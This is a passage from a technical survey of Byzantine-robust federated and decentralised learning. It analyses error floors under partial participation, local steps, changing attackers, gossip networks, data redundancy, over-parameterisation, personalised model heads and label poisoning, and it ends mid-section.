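Larger samples require more communication, which sampling was meant to reduce. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the damage a bad round can do. The server keeps a running estimate of the honest gradient. In most rounds, a few sampled clients send only the change in their gradient between the last two models. Smoothness limits the length of an honest change to $L\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|$, so the server shortens any change longer than twice that length. Even if every sampled client is Byzantine, the estimate moves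 only a little, and it moves less as consecutive models get closer together.

Errors can still build up, so with a small probability $q_0$ the server samples a large group and asks for full gradients. With 20 Byzantine clients, any group of more than 40 has an honest majority. The floor is of order

$$\frac{c\,(f/n)\,G^2}{q_0},$$

where $c$ is the constant from the definition of an agnostic robust aggregator. Allouah and colleagues criticise the factor $1/q_0$. To keep the total number of gradients comparable to ordinary training, $q_0$ has to be about one over the number of examples each client holds. With 1,000 examples per client, the guaranteed floor is 1,000 times higher.

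When all clients have the same data, $G=0$ and the error floor is zero. Malinovsky and colleagues tested this case with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and sampled four per round. The attackers behaved honestly until they had a majority in the sample, which happens in about 3% of rounds, and then sent the vector that returns the model to its starting point. The model stayed at its starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. The paper also applies clipping to momentum methods for neural networks, but without a proof.

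*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) prevents an unlucky sample from raising the Byzantine share of the aggregated vectors. The server stores the latest momentum vector from every client and aggregates all $n$ stored vectors in each round, although only the sampled clients send new ones. If 20% of all clients are Byzantine, 20% of the aggregated vectors come from Byzantine clients, whichever clients are sampled.

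If the server samples each client with probability $p$, the stored vectors change according to

$$m_i^t=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1}+\alpha\, g_i^t & \text{if the server samples client } i,\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A new gradient arrives with probability $p$ and gets weight $\alpha$, so its average weight is $\alpha p$, and the old vector's weight falls by the same amount. Leaving the vectors of absent clients unchanged would give the same average, but it would make the weight of old gradients random, which adds variance proportional to the squared length of the stored vector.

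The floor is of order $c\,(f/n)\,G^2$ for every sampling probability, so $h$ and $G$ keep their original meaning. The theorem requires

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{60c\,\big(B^2+\alpha(1-p)\big)} .$$

With $c=10$, $B=0$, $\alpha=1$ and $p=0.1$, this condition allows only one Byzantine client in 540. But the step size in the theorem also limits $\alpha$, and under that limit the part of the condition containing $\alpha$ always holds. For $B=0$, an honest majority is therefore enough, but convergence is slower. With 80 honest clients and 20 Byzantine ones, the largest permitted step is about 108 times smaller than the theorem would otherwise allow.

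Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and sampled each client with a probability of 10%. During the first epoch, Byzantine clients outnumbered honest ones in a sample, and robust rules that used only the sampled clients collapsed. The new method was the most accurate in most settings when combined with centred clipping, but it did poorly with some other rules. It must store one full-size vector per client, and Otsuka and colleagues have not tested it against attacks designed to exploit old momentum.

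### Several local steps between messages

To reduce communication, clients often take $K$ gradient steps on their own data before reporting the change in their model. Clients with different data then move towards different models, which is called client drift.

Drift can cause an error even when every worker is honest. In the earlier example, twelve honest workers have the gradient $(\theta+1)/3$ and four have $3\theta-1$, so the best model is $\theta=0$. If all of them train until they reach their own best models, twelve report −1 and four report 1/3, and the average is −2/3. With ten local steps of size 0.1, training settles at −0.29, where the squared honest gradient is 0.086. With ten steps of size 0.01, it settles at −0.03, where the squared honest gradient is 0.0009.

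Cutting the step size by ten reduced the error about a hundredfold because drift enters as a square. After a few local steps, a client's model has moved by up to about $\gamma_cK$ times the length of its gradient, where $\gamma_c$ is the client's step size. Smoothness limits the resulting change in its gradient to $L$ times that distance. In Allouah and colleagues' theorem, drift adds

$$\frac{10}{3}\,(K-1)\,(\gamma_cL)^2\,\big(\sigma^2+4K\,G^2\big)$$

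to the bound on the squared gradient. This addition is zero for $K=1$, and the part with $G^2$ grows roughly as $K^2$. The server can scale the reported movement up before applying it, so clients can take small steps without slowing the model down. If $\gamma_c$ also shrinks as the number of rounds grows, drift slows training but adds nothing to the floor.

Local steps also help against attackers. A client's total movement reflects about $K$ gradients, so the noise partly cancels, and the floor becomes $\kappa(\sigma^2/K+G^2)$, ignoring constants. With $\sigma^2=4$ and $G^2=1$, it falls from $5\kappa$ for one local step to $1.25\kappa$ for sixteen. In an earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi, the floor grew in proportion to $K$. Allouah and colleagues' experiments used 5 to 35 local steps with $\gamma_c$ proportional to $1/K$, and more steps gave higher accuracy under the stronger attacks.

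Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, correct the drift directly by pulling each client's update towards a common reference direction. The pull is stronger the more the two directions differ. When some clients may be Byzantine, the server computes the reference from a small dataset that it trusts. This relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious clients, as trusted data did in the previous section.

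### When the Byzantine workers change

Local momentum exposes attackers only if the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. If workers can switch sides, the same memory preserves old attacks.

Suppose four of twenty workers are Byzantine at any time, and honest momentum uses $\beta=0.99$. In the first round, four workers add a false gradient of 100 to their momentum, which shifts it by $0.01\times100=1$. In each later round, four new workers do the same while the others behave honestly. After five rounds, all twenty momentum vectors have shifted by between 0.96 and 1 in the same direction. No rule can find an outlier among them, although sixteen workers were honest in every round. Half of the shift remains 69 steps later.

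Longer memory makes this worse. The theory for a fixed set of dishonest workers sets $1-\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so momentum averages over about $\sqrt T$ steps. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, show that an attack designed for momentum can defeat it if the set of dishonest workers changes in only on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds.

Their own method, DynaBRO, reduces noise within a single round. In each round the server draws a random number $J$, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Every worker computes $2^J$ gradients at the current model. Let $\hat g^j$ be the robust aggregate when each worker averages $2^j$ of its gradients. The server moves the model along

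$$\hat g^0+2^J\big(\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}\big),$$

and uses $\hat g^0$ alone if $2^J$ exceeds $T$. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so on average the differences add up and all but the last aggregate cancel. The result has the same small bias as if every worker had averaged about $T$ gradients, but the average cost is only of order $\log T$ gradients per round.

Changes between rounds do no harm, because nothing carries over. They also do not contradict Karimireddy and colleagues' limit on methods without memory, since each worker sends several gradients within a round. If a worker switches during a round, a filter discards the difference $\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}$ when it is suspiciously large. Let $T_d$ be the number of rounds with such switches and $V$ the largest possible length of the gradient noise. Apart from logarithms, the squared gradient is at most of order

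$$V\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0(\kappa+1/n)}{T}}+V^2\Big(\kappa+\frac1n\Big)\frac{T_d}{T}.$$

The rate stays the same with up to about $\sqrt T$ such rounds, for example 100 in a run of 10,000. If switches occur in a fixed share of rounds, the second term becomes an error floor.

The theorem assumes that all workers hold the same data, so $G=0$ and the honest loss doesn't depend on which workers are honest. If their data differed, the loss that training should minimise would change whenever the set of honest workers changed. Dorfman and colleagues report that applying their method directly to that case gives suboptimal bounds.

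One experiment trained a digit classifier with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and drew a new Byzantine group at regular intervals. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed when the group changed every 100 steps, while $\beta=0.9$ still worked with changes every 20 steps. DynaBRO without its filter was stable at every interval tested, down to five steps. On CIFAR-10, momentum with $\beta=0.9$ was slightly better when few workers were Byzantine at a time, but DynaBRO was much better when Byzantine workers were often in the majority.

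### Networks without a server

In a decentralised network, each worker, or node, keeps its own model and exchanges it only with its neighbours. After each gradient step, the node moves its model towards theirs, a procedure called gossip. An honest majority in the whole network is no longer enough, because a node may depend on a few links for all its information about distant nodes.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) proves this with two groups, A and B, of $N$ honest nodes each. One link joins the groups, and each group has a link to the same Byzantine node. Every node in A holds the number 0, and the goal is to find the honest average. In the first case, B also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to be linked to a third group that holds 1. In the second case, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0. In both cases, A appears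 to have one neighbouring group that holds 0 and one that holds 1, but the honest average is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. With a single Byzantine node, A's answer is therefore wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the cases, however large $N$ is.

Two numbers therefore replace the Byzantine fraction. Each node assigns weights that add up to 1 to its neighbours and itself, and $w$ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours. The spectral gap $\phi$ measures how well the honest nodes are connected to one another. One round of plain averaging among them reduces their distance from their average to at most $1-\phi$ times its previous value, so $\phi=1$ if every honest node is directly connected to every other and $\phi=0$ if the honest network is disconnected.

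He and colleagues use ClippedGossip, in which each node limits how far any neighbour's model can pull its own. If $w$ is at most of order $\phi^2$, the floor is of order

$$\frac{w\,G^2}{\phi^2}.$$

With 10% Byzantine weight and $\phi=0.35$, values that He and colleagues consider reasonable, the bound is $0.82\,G^2$, compared with $0.1\,G^2$ in a fully connected network. Adding links between honest nodes lowers the floor. In one of their networks, which has two groups joined by a single link, adding one random link raised $\phi$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which cuts the bound by a factor of 3.4 at the same $w$.

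In the same network without attackers, one group's nodes held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other group's nodes held 5 to 9. The geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only about 50% accuracy because they discarded the single message from the other group as an outlier. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging.

The theory behind ClippedGossip uses a clipping length that depends on which neighbours are honest, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*. In their experiments, He and colleagues chose the length by a practical rule, which their theorem does not cover.

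Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, close this gap and give a sharper condition. Suppose all links have equal weight and every honest node has at most $f$ Byzantine neighbours. Each node measures its difference from every neighbour and shortens the $2f$ longest differences to the length of the $2f$-th longest. Let $a$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. It equals $h$ if every pair of the $h$ honest nodes is linked, and is close to zero if only a few links keep the network connected. This rule brings the honest nodes closer to their average whenever $4f<a$. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this from $a$ and $f$ alone unless $2f<a$.

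The table applies both conditions to sixteen honest nodes.

| Links between the 16 honest nodes | a | Byzantine neighbours per node, practical rule | Limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Two groups of 8, each node linked to 4 in the other group | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Two groups of 8, each node linked to 1 in the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of 8 with a single link between them | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

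If every node is linked to every other, the limit $2f<h$ means that fewer than a third of all nodes may be Byzantine, compared with fewer than half when there is a server. The limit is stricter without a server because a Byzantine node can send different models to different neighbours. The practical rule tolerates just under a fifth, so four Byzantine nodes among twenty are just too many.

The floor also depends on how often nodes communicate. With one round of gossip per gradient step, Gaucher and colleagues prove a floor of order $G^2/\phi^2$ that stays above zero even as the Byzantine influence goes to zero. Several rounds per gradient step reduce it to order $rG^2/\phi$, where $r=4f/a$ is well below 1. Each extra round brings the honest models closer together but also gives attackers another chance to shift the honest average, so the floor cannot reach zero.

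Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that targets the weakest part of the network by pushing apart the groups of honest nodes connected by the fewest links. It damaged ClippedGossip and two other methods more than the standard attacks they tried did, but their own rule held up well.

The proof constructs one network with a small $a$ where every algorithm fails, but this does not mean that every network with that value fails. A guarantee based on other properties of the network might allow more attackers. According to work by Takezawa and colleagues, described in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026), bounds that use only the spectral gap can be too pessimistic even without Byzantine nodes. They obtained a more precise bound by using all the eigenvalues.

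## What makes the floor shrink or disappear?

For given values of $G$, $B$, $f$ and $h$, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below $fG^2/(h-(1+B^2)f)$. A lower floor therefore requires smaller values of $G$ and $B$, which measure how much the honest workers differ. Larger models, shared data, more examples per worker and personal output layers can reduce these differences.

### One model that fits every honest worker

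The floor is proportional to $G^2$, so it disappears when $G=0$. The dissimilarity condition then requires every honest worker's gradient to be zero wherever their average gradient is zero, including at a model that minimises their average loss. A model can usually meet this condition when it has enough parameters to fit all the training examples at once, which researchers call over-parameterisation.

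In the running example, the target output is 1 for eight honest workers and −1 for eight others. A model with one parameter gives everyone the same output, so $G^2=1$. Suppose the inputs also include the worker's group, $g=1$ or $g=-1$, and the model outputs $a+bg$. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ then gives the correct output for both groups. If the groups' prediction errors are $r_1$ and $r_2$, their gradients are $r_1(1,1)$ and $r_2(1,-1)$. The variance of these gradients is $\frac12(r_1^2+r_2^2)$, which is also the squared length of their average. So $G=0$ and $B^2=1$, and the floor of the trimmed mean falls from 1/3 to 0.

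The second parameter helps only because the groups' inputs differ. If two hospitals give different diagnoses for identical symptoms, a model cannot fit both, however many parameters it has.

Extra parameters can also turn a large $G$ into a large $B$. If the honest workers form $k$ equal groups, and the gradients of different groups are at right angles, the same calculation gives $B^2=k-1$. By the breakdown point given earlier, each group then needs more honest members than there are attackers. If each of the sixteen honest workers holds information that no other worker has, $B^2=15$ and training cannot tolerate even one attacker.

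With noisy gradients and local momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their paper on bucketing that, when $G=0$, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-60c\frac fn B^2}\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0}{T}\Big(c\frac fn+\frac1n\Big)}+\frac{L\Delta_0}{T}\right),$$

where $c$ is the constant of an agnostic robust aggregator. Both terms vanish as training continues. The theorem requires $B^2<n/(60cf)$, which for the trimmed mean in the running example means $B^2<0.1$. The two-parameter model has $B^2=1$, so the theorem does not cover it, although robust gradient descent with exact gradients converges there.

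Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this condition is not strict in practice, because a smaller $B$ with a larger $G$ can describe the same gradients over a large region of models. However, a positive $G$ makes the error floor nonzero again.

### Why the aggregation rule has to adapt

When $G=0$, the honest gradients become more alike as training approaches the optimum, so malicious gradients are easier to distinguish from them. An aggregation rule benefits from this only if its error shrinks with the differences between the honest gradients.

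In the earlier example with $G=0$, where twelve honest workers send $\theta/3$ and four send $3\theta$, the trimmed mean converges to the optimum. Suppose the server instead uses centred clipping with a fixed guess of 0 and a fixed radius of 1, and the four attackers send large positive numbers. The server clips each of these numbers to 1, so each attacker contributes 1/20 to the aggregate, however close the honest gradients are to zero. The aggregate is $0.8\theta+0.2$ near the optimum, so training stops at $\theta=-1/4$ with a squared honest gradient of 1/16. With a radius of $\tau$, it stops at $-\tau/4$.

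Removing this error would require the clipping radius to shrink with the spread of the honest gradients, which the server does not know. Karimireddy and colleagues call clipping that adapts automatically an important open question. Rules with a finite κ adapt by definition, because their squared error is bounded by κ times the actual variance of the honest vectors.

### Do large models meet the condition?

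Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect of model size by widening a small digit classifier. Twenty workers, three of them Byzantine, trained it on data sorted by digit. Wider networks reached a lower training loss and had a lower measured $B^2$. These results support the theory for a small network on an easy task, but they do not show that $G$ is close to zero for large models.

For large language models, $G=0$ requires a single model that predicts each honest worker's text as well as any model of that kind could. It doesn't have to predict every next word correctly, which is impossible because most sentences can continue in several ways. The condition fails if two workers' texts continue the same passage in systematically different ways, unless something in the passage reveals the source. Training also has to run long enough to find such a model, and it may stop well before that if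 the model sees each text only once or twice.

The guarantee covers only the honest workers' loss. An over-parameterised model usually has many minima, which can behave differently on inputs that no honest worker holds, and attackers may influence which minimum training reaches. Karimireddy and colleagues do not analyse such targeted attacks, known as backdoors.

### Only the optimum matters for convex losses

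For convex losses, the differences between workers matter only at the best honest model $\theta_*$. Let $V_*$ be the mean squared length of the honest gradients there. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that, if $\kappa(3L_{\max}/\mu-1)\le1$, robust gradient descent satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}_H^* \;\le\; \frac{3\kappa}{\mu}V_* + e^{-\frac{\mu}{3L}T}\Delta_0 .$$

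The condition keeps $\kappa B^2$ below 2/3, so the factor $1/(1-\kappa B^2)$ in the general bound is at most 3. If all honest workers' losses have their minimum at the same model, $V_*=0$ and the floor is zero, however much the gradients differ elsewhere. The earlier least-squares problem with two data points is an example.

The condition is demanding when the losses have different curvatures. In the running example, $\kappa=1/3$ allows $L_{\max}/\mu$ to be at most 4/3.

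When the conditions hold, the floor is close to the best possible. The lower bound uses worst-case losses of equal curvature, for which $V_*$ equals $G^2$. On these losses, no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer than $\kappa V_*/(2\mu)$ to the minimum, where κ is the best possible coefficient. The trimmed mean's guarantee is within a factor of six of this bound. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee is also tight when curvatures differ.

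### Losses that overlap enough for exact recovery

A shared minimum is necessary for an algorithm to find the best honest model exactly. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identified the exact condition for convex, differentiable losses. They call it 2f-redundancy, and it requires every group of $n-2f$ workers (twelve in the running example) to have the same non-empty set of models that minimise all the losses in the group. The definition uses the losses that all twenty workers would have if they were honest.

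To see why a shared minimum is necessary, suppose an algorithm always finds the exact minimum of the honest workers' total loss. If all twenty workers are honest, its output $\hat\theta$ minimises the sum of all twenty losses. If worker 7 is Byzantine but reports the same loss, the server receives the same information and returns $\hat\theta$ again, so $\hat\theta$ must also minimise the sum of the other nineteen losses. Both sums have zero gradient at $\hat\theta$, so their difference, worker 7's loss, does too. The same argument applies to each worker, so $\hat\theta$ minimises every loss.

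Redundancy also requires that any twelve workers are enough to determine the shared minimum. In the earlier example of a rare symptom, at least nine of the twenty hospitals must therefore have seen it. Otherwise, none of the hospitals in some group of twelve would have seen it. If four of the nine are Byzantine, the other five are honest and can outvote them.

Researchers disagree about how often real systems meet this condition. Liu reports the view that redundancy occurs naturally in distributed sensing and learning. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* agrees that redundancy holds when every worker's loss is the expected loss over one common distribution, but considers identical distributions rare in practice and notes that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve.

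That paper therefore relaxes the condition, requiring only that the minimisers for any $n-f$ workers and for any $n-2f$ or more of those workers be within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. This condition is necessary to guarantee an output within $\epsilon$ of the best honest model, and sufficient to guarantee one within $2\epsilon$. The result holds even for losses that are neither convex nor differentiable. Multiplying every loss by ten raises the squared gradient a hundredfold but leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged, because $\epsilon$ is a distance between models. However, $\epsilon$ is hard to calculate because it requires finding the minimum for each possible honest set.

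Without any redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya still obtain a guarantee for non-negative losses. Their algorithm finds a model at which some $h-f$ honest workers have a total loss no higher than the lowest possible total for all $h$. This guarantee is weak, since in the running example it allows $\theta=1$, which suits only half of the honest workers. The lowest total for the sixteen honest workers is 8, at $\theta=0$. At $\theta=1$, eight workers have a loss of 0 and eight have a loss of 2, so the twelve lowest losses also total 8.

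### Giving several workers the same data

A server that controls the data can create redundancy itself. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this suits training in a public cloud or on volunteers' computers, but not ordinary federated learning.

Suppose the server splits the data into twenty blocks and gives each block to nine workers. Each worker computes and sends the gradients of its nine blocks. At most four of the nine answers for any block are dishonest, so the majority answer is the exact gradient of that block. The server can then average the twenty block gradients without error, even when the blocks have different minima. Gupta and Vaidya's condition does not apply, because the server knows which workers should give identical answers. Eight copies would not be enough, since four dishonest workers could tie the vote with four honest ones. In general, exact recovery by voting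 needs $2f+1$ copies, and each worker does $2f+1$ times as much computation and communication.

Fewer copies can still lower the floor. Let each worker receive $r$ of $N$ blocks at random and send only the average of their gradients. If the block gradients have variance $V$ around their overall average, one worker's average has an expected squared distance from it of

$$\frac{N-r}{(N-1)\,r}\,V .$$

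On average, the variance among the honest workers is no larger than this, because it measures distances from their own mean. The table uses $N=20$, $V=1$ and the trimmed mean with $\kappa=1/3$.

| Blocks per worker, r | Computation per worker | Expected variance, at most | Floor with four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2× | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5× | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| 9, averaged | 9× | 0.064 | 0.021 |
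| 9, with a vote on each block | 9× | – | 0 |
| 20 | 20× | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the computation roughly halves the floor. With nine blocks per worker, voting removes the floor, but each worker must send nine vectors instead of one.

### More examples for each worker

If all honest workers draw their data from one distribution, their losses differ only because each has a finite sample. Let $\nu^2$ be the variance of one example's gradient. The gradient of a worker with $m$ examples has variance $\nu^2/m$ around the true gradient, so $G^2$ is about $\nu^2/m$ and the floor is about $\kappa\nu^2/m$. With $\nu^2=4$, $m=1{,}000$ and $\kappa=1/3$, the floor is about 0.0013.

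Local momentum does not reduce this error, but the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of examples $m$ grows. The average of the honest workers' gradients also differs from the true gradient, with a squared error of $\nu^2/(hm)$. Up to constants, the total is therefore $(\kappa+1/h)\,\nu^2/m$, with the same combination of κ and $1/h$ as the error from gradient noise.

The bound based on κ is too pessimistic when $m$ is large and the distribution of examples does not change with $m$, because the average of $m$ gradients then nearly follows a bell curve. Suppose a model has one parameter and the true gradient is either 0 or $\delta$, so the honest workers' gradients follow one of two overlapping bell curves. Attackers who control a fraction $p$ of the workers can make the two cases indistinguishable if the area of one curve that lies outside the other is at most $p/(1-p)$. With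 $p=20\%$, they can do this when $\delta=0.64\,\nu/\sqrt m$, and any estimate of the gradient is then off by at least $0.32\,\nu/\sqrt m$ in one of the two cases.

The table gives the largest squared error due to attackers in a very large system, as a multiple of $\nu^2/m$.

| | 20% Byzantine | 1% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.10 | 0.00016 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.00016 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.18 | 0.00074 |
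| Best bound from κ alone | 0.33 | 0.010 |

The median reaches the limit, although its κ is far worse than the trimmed mean's. Its κ reflects inputs in which the honest workers form two separate groups, and this does not happen when their gradients follow a bell curve. If the individual gradients are skewed, the median also has an error of order $\nu/m$.

For small $p$, the limit is proportional to $p^2$, so the best achievable squared error is of order

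$$\Big(\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2+\frac1n\Big)\frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

With ten attackers among 1,000 workers, the second part is about six times as large as the limit on the attackers' effect, so collecting more data helps more than improving the defence.

### The number of parameters

Suppose the model has $d$ parameters and $\nu^2$ is the variance of one example's gradient in each coordinate. Attackers can shift the median of every coordinate at once, so with 20% Byzantine workers the total squared error of the coordinate-wise median is $0.10\,d\,\nu^2/m$. Bounds based on κ also grow with $d$, because κ multiplies the total variance over all coordinates. In the bell-curve argument, however, the true gradient shifts along only one direction, so the limit is $0.10\,\nu^2/m$ for any $d$.

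If there are enough workers, rules that look for directions in which the received vectors vary unusually can limit the attackers' effect more than coordinate-wise rules can. Karimireddy and colleagues consider Data and Diggavi's versions infeasible for large models because the rules' running time grows at least as $d^2$. Even with such a rule, the honest average has a sampling error of $d\nu^2/(hm)$, which grows with $d$.

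Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derived $G$ and $B$ for linear regression instead of assuming them. Honest worker $i$ has its own true model $\theta_i^*$ and receives $\tau$ new examples in each round. For a single output, its gradient is

$$2\,(\theta-\theta_i^*)\,\hat\Sigma_i-\text{noise},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of the worker's inputs in that round. The true covariance is the identity matrix for every worker. With unlimited data, two workers' gradients therefore differ by $2(\theta_j^*-\theta_i^*)$ at every model, so $B=0$. With finite data, the sampling error in $\hat\Sigma_i$ multiplies the distance from $\theta_i^*$, and this creates a $B^2$ proportional to $1/\tau$. $G^2$ has a part from label noise, which also shrinks as $1/\tau$, and a part from the distances between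 the true models, which does not.

With enough data, $\kappa B^2<1$ therefore holds for any finite $\kappa$. This is consistent with the lower breakdown point for positive $B$, because the assumption of identical covariances excludes the differences in curvature that cause a large $B$. For example, it rules out hospitals that never see a certain symptom.

The theorem also requires a very large amount of data. It assumes that no input vector is longer than $R$, and the identity covariance implies $R^2\ge d$. The required number of examples grows as $(R^2+1)^2$, so with $d=1{,}000$ each worker needs at least a million new examples in every round, before constants and logarithms. The label-noise term in the bound contains $R^2d/\tau$ times the noise variance of one label, whereas a direct calculation of its variance gives $4d/\tau$ times that noise variance. Toso and colleagues extend the analysis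 to nonlinear regression under further conditions, including that all honest workers have the same input distribution. They leave the analysis of reused data sets to future work.

### Sharing only part of the model

Unlike more data, letting each worker keep its own output layer can remove the differences between the workers' true models, if the rest of the model suits everyone. The goal is then to learn a shared part that works well with each worker's own layer, so the earlier lower bound for a single model no longer applies.

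*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) splits each model into a shared representation, which turns an input into a list of features, and a personal linear layer called a head, which turns the features into a prediction. In every round, each honest worker fits its head to the current representation. It then uses a second batch to compute a gradient for the representation and sends its local momentum to the server. The server aggregates the momentum vectors with a robust rule and never receives the heads.

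A small example shows how this removes the floor. Suppose the correct output is $b_*\cdot x$ for eight honest workers and $-b_*\cdot x$ for the other eight, where $b_*$ is a unit vector and the inputs $x$ have identity covariance. For a single linear model with squared-error loss, the honest gradients are $\theta-b_*$ and $\theta+b_*$, so $G^2=1$ and the floor is 1/3, as in the running example.

Now let the shared representation be $b\cdot x$ and let worker $i$ multiply it by a personal head $h_i$. If the worker's correct output is $a_i\,b_*\cdot x$, its best head is $h_i=a_i\,(b\cdot b_*)/\|b\|^2$. With this head, the gradient for $b$ is

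$$-a_i^2\,\frac{b\cdot b_*}{\|b\|^2}\,b_\perp ,$$

where $b_\perp$ is the part of $b_*$ at right angles to $b$. The sign of $a_i$ cancels, so the two groups send identical gradients and any rule with a finite κ recovers their average exactly. If half the workers have $a_i=1$ and half have $a_i=2$, the gradients differ, but they all shrink to zero as $b$ aligns with $b_*$. In that case $G=0$ and $B^2=0.36$.

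The general theorem covers nonlinear representations. It assumes that each honest worker's outputs come from a shared representation $\phi_*$ and a personal head $h_i^*$, plus label noise. After each worker has fitted its head, the honest gradients differ only because of sampling error, batch noise and errors in the current representation. The bound on the average squared gradient has no lasting term for differences between workers. Its optimisation and batch-noise terms fall as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

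Several assumptions support this result:

- Training starts close to the true representation and stays close to it. In the example, a start with $b$ at right angles to $b_*$ gives a zero gradient, so training never begins.
- The honest workers' heads together make use of every part of the representation.
- Workers fit their heads exactly in every round and use new data for each of the two batches.
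- κ is below a cap that depends on the smoothness and curvature of the problem. Toso and colleagues leave open whether this cap is necessary.

A sampling error remains. Its largest part is of order $\kappa\,p\,\sigma^2/\tau$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in the representation, $\tau$ is the number of examples in each worker's batch, and $\sigma^2$ here measures the label noise. With a million parameters and 1,000 examples per batch, this is $1{,}000\,\kappa\sigma^2$. The theorem therefore explains how the differences between workers disappear, but its bound is too large to predict the error of a typical neural network.

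In experiments with 50 honest and five Byzantine clients per round, the method scored 38 to 42 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 than robust training of one common model. For example, it reached 88% accuracy instead of 46% when the Byzantine clients copied an honest one. However, each client had images from only two of the ten classes and tested its model on its own kind of data. Part of the gain therefore comes from an easier task, because a personal head can learn to choose between two classes while the common model has to choose between ten.

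The results on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, are better evidence of robustness. With five clients copying an honest one, the method's accuracy stayed near 90% even when only ten honest clients joined each round, while the common model became much worse. The benefit was smaller when Toso and colleagues predicted exam scores for pupils from 139 schools. The mean squared error fell from about 0.76 to 0.63 under an attack that stays within the honest workers' variance, but only from 0.65 to 0.63 when the attackers copied an honest school.

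## Is the floor lower when dishonest workers can only corrupt their data?

The floor can also fall because the dishonest workers can do less, even if the honest workers differ as much as before. A Byzantine worker may send any vector. In many systems, a more realistic attacker runs the training software correctly on false data. This is called data poisoning. In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the inputs alone. For example, someone who wants to get past an organisation's spam filter can mark spam as legitimate mail, while the mail program computes and sends gradients as usual.

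Restricting dishonest workers to corrupting their data does not by itself lower the floor, because the attackers in the general lower bound already follow the protocol, using invented data. The floor falls only if something also limits how far false data can push a gradient. Under such a limit, the plain average can be the best rule available, even though a single Byzantine worker who can send any gradient can control it completely.

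### The error of the plain average

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, assume that each poisoned worker's gradient is at most a distance $A$ from the honest average at every model. The average of all $n$ gradients differs from the honest average by $1/n$ times the sum of $f$ such distances at most, so its squared error is at most

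$$\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2A^2 .$$

When workers compute exact gradients, the floor follows directly from this error by the one-step inequality for robust gradient descent. The bound holds even if most workers are poisoned. The impossibility result for dishonest majorities does not apply because it relied on false data that could be arbitrarily far from the honest data, which $A$ rules out.

In the running example, eight honest workers have the target output 1 and eight have −1. Suppose four poisoned workers can choose only between these two targets, and all choose 1. The server receives $\theta-1$ from twelve workers and $\theta+1$ from eight.

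- The plain average is $\theta-0.2$. Training stops at 0.2, where the squared honest gradient is 0.04. This equals the bound, since $A=1$.
- The trimmed mean discards four copies of each value, and the remaining twelve average $\theta-\frac13$. The squared honest gradient ends at 0.11.
- The median follows the majority to $\theta=1$, where the squared honest gradient is 1.

The robust rules do worse because there are no outliers to remove. Discarding values only gives the majority more weight.

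The plain average's advantage depends on the limit on the poisoned workers' targets. If they could choose any target $M$, the plain average would stop at $M/5$, while the trimmed mean would still stop at 1/3 for every $M\ge1$. The plain average would therefore be worse once $M$ exceeds 5/3.

### Why changing a label has a limited effect

Softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, gives each of $K$ classes a probability $p_k$. For an input vector $a$, the gradient has one block per class, equal to $a(p_k-1)$ for the labelled class and $a\,p_k$ for the others. Changing the label adds $a$ to one block and subtracts it from another, so it moves the example's gradient by $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$, whatever the model's parameters are.

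For inputs without negative entries, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average input vector among the workers. They measure the differences between honest workers by ξ, the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average, which is at least as large as $G$. When each honest worker holds only examples of a class that no other worker has, ξ is of the same order as this limit on $A$. In that case, honest gradients can be about as far from the average as poisoned gradients computed from changed labels.

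### When the plain average is the best rule

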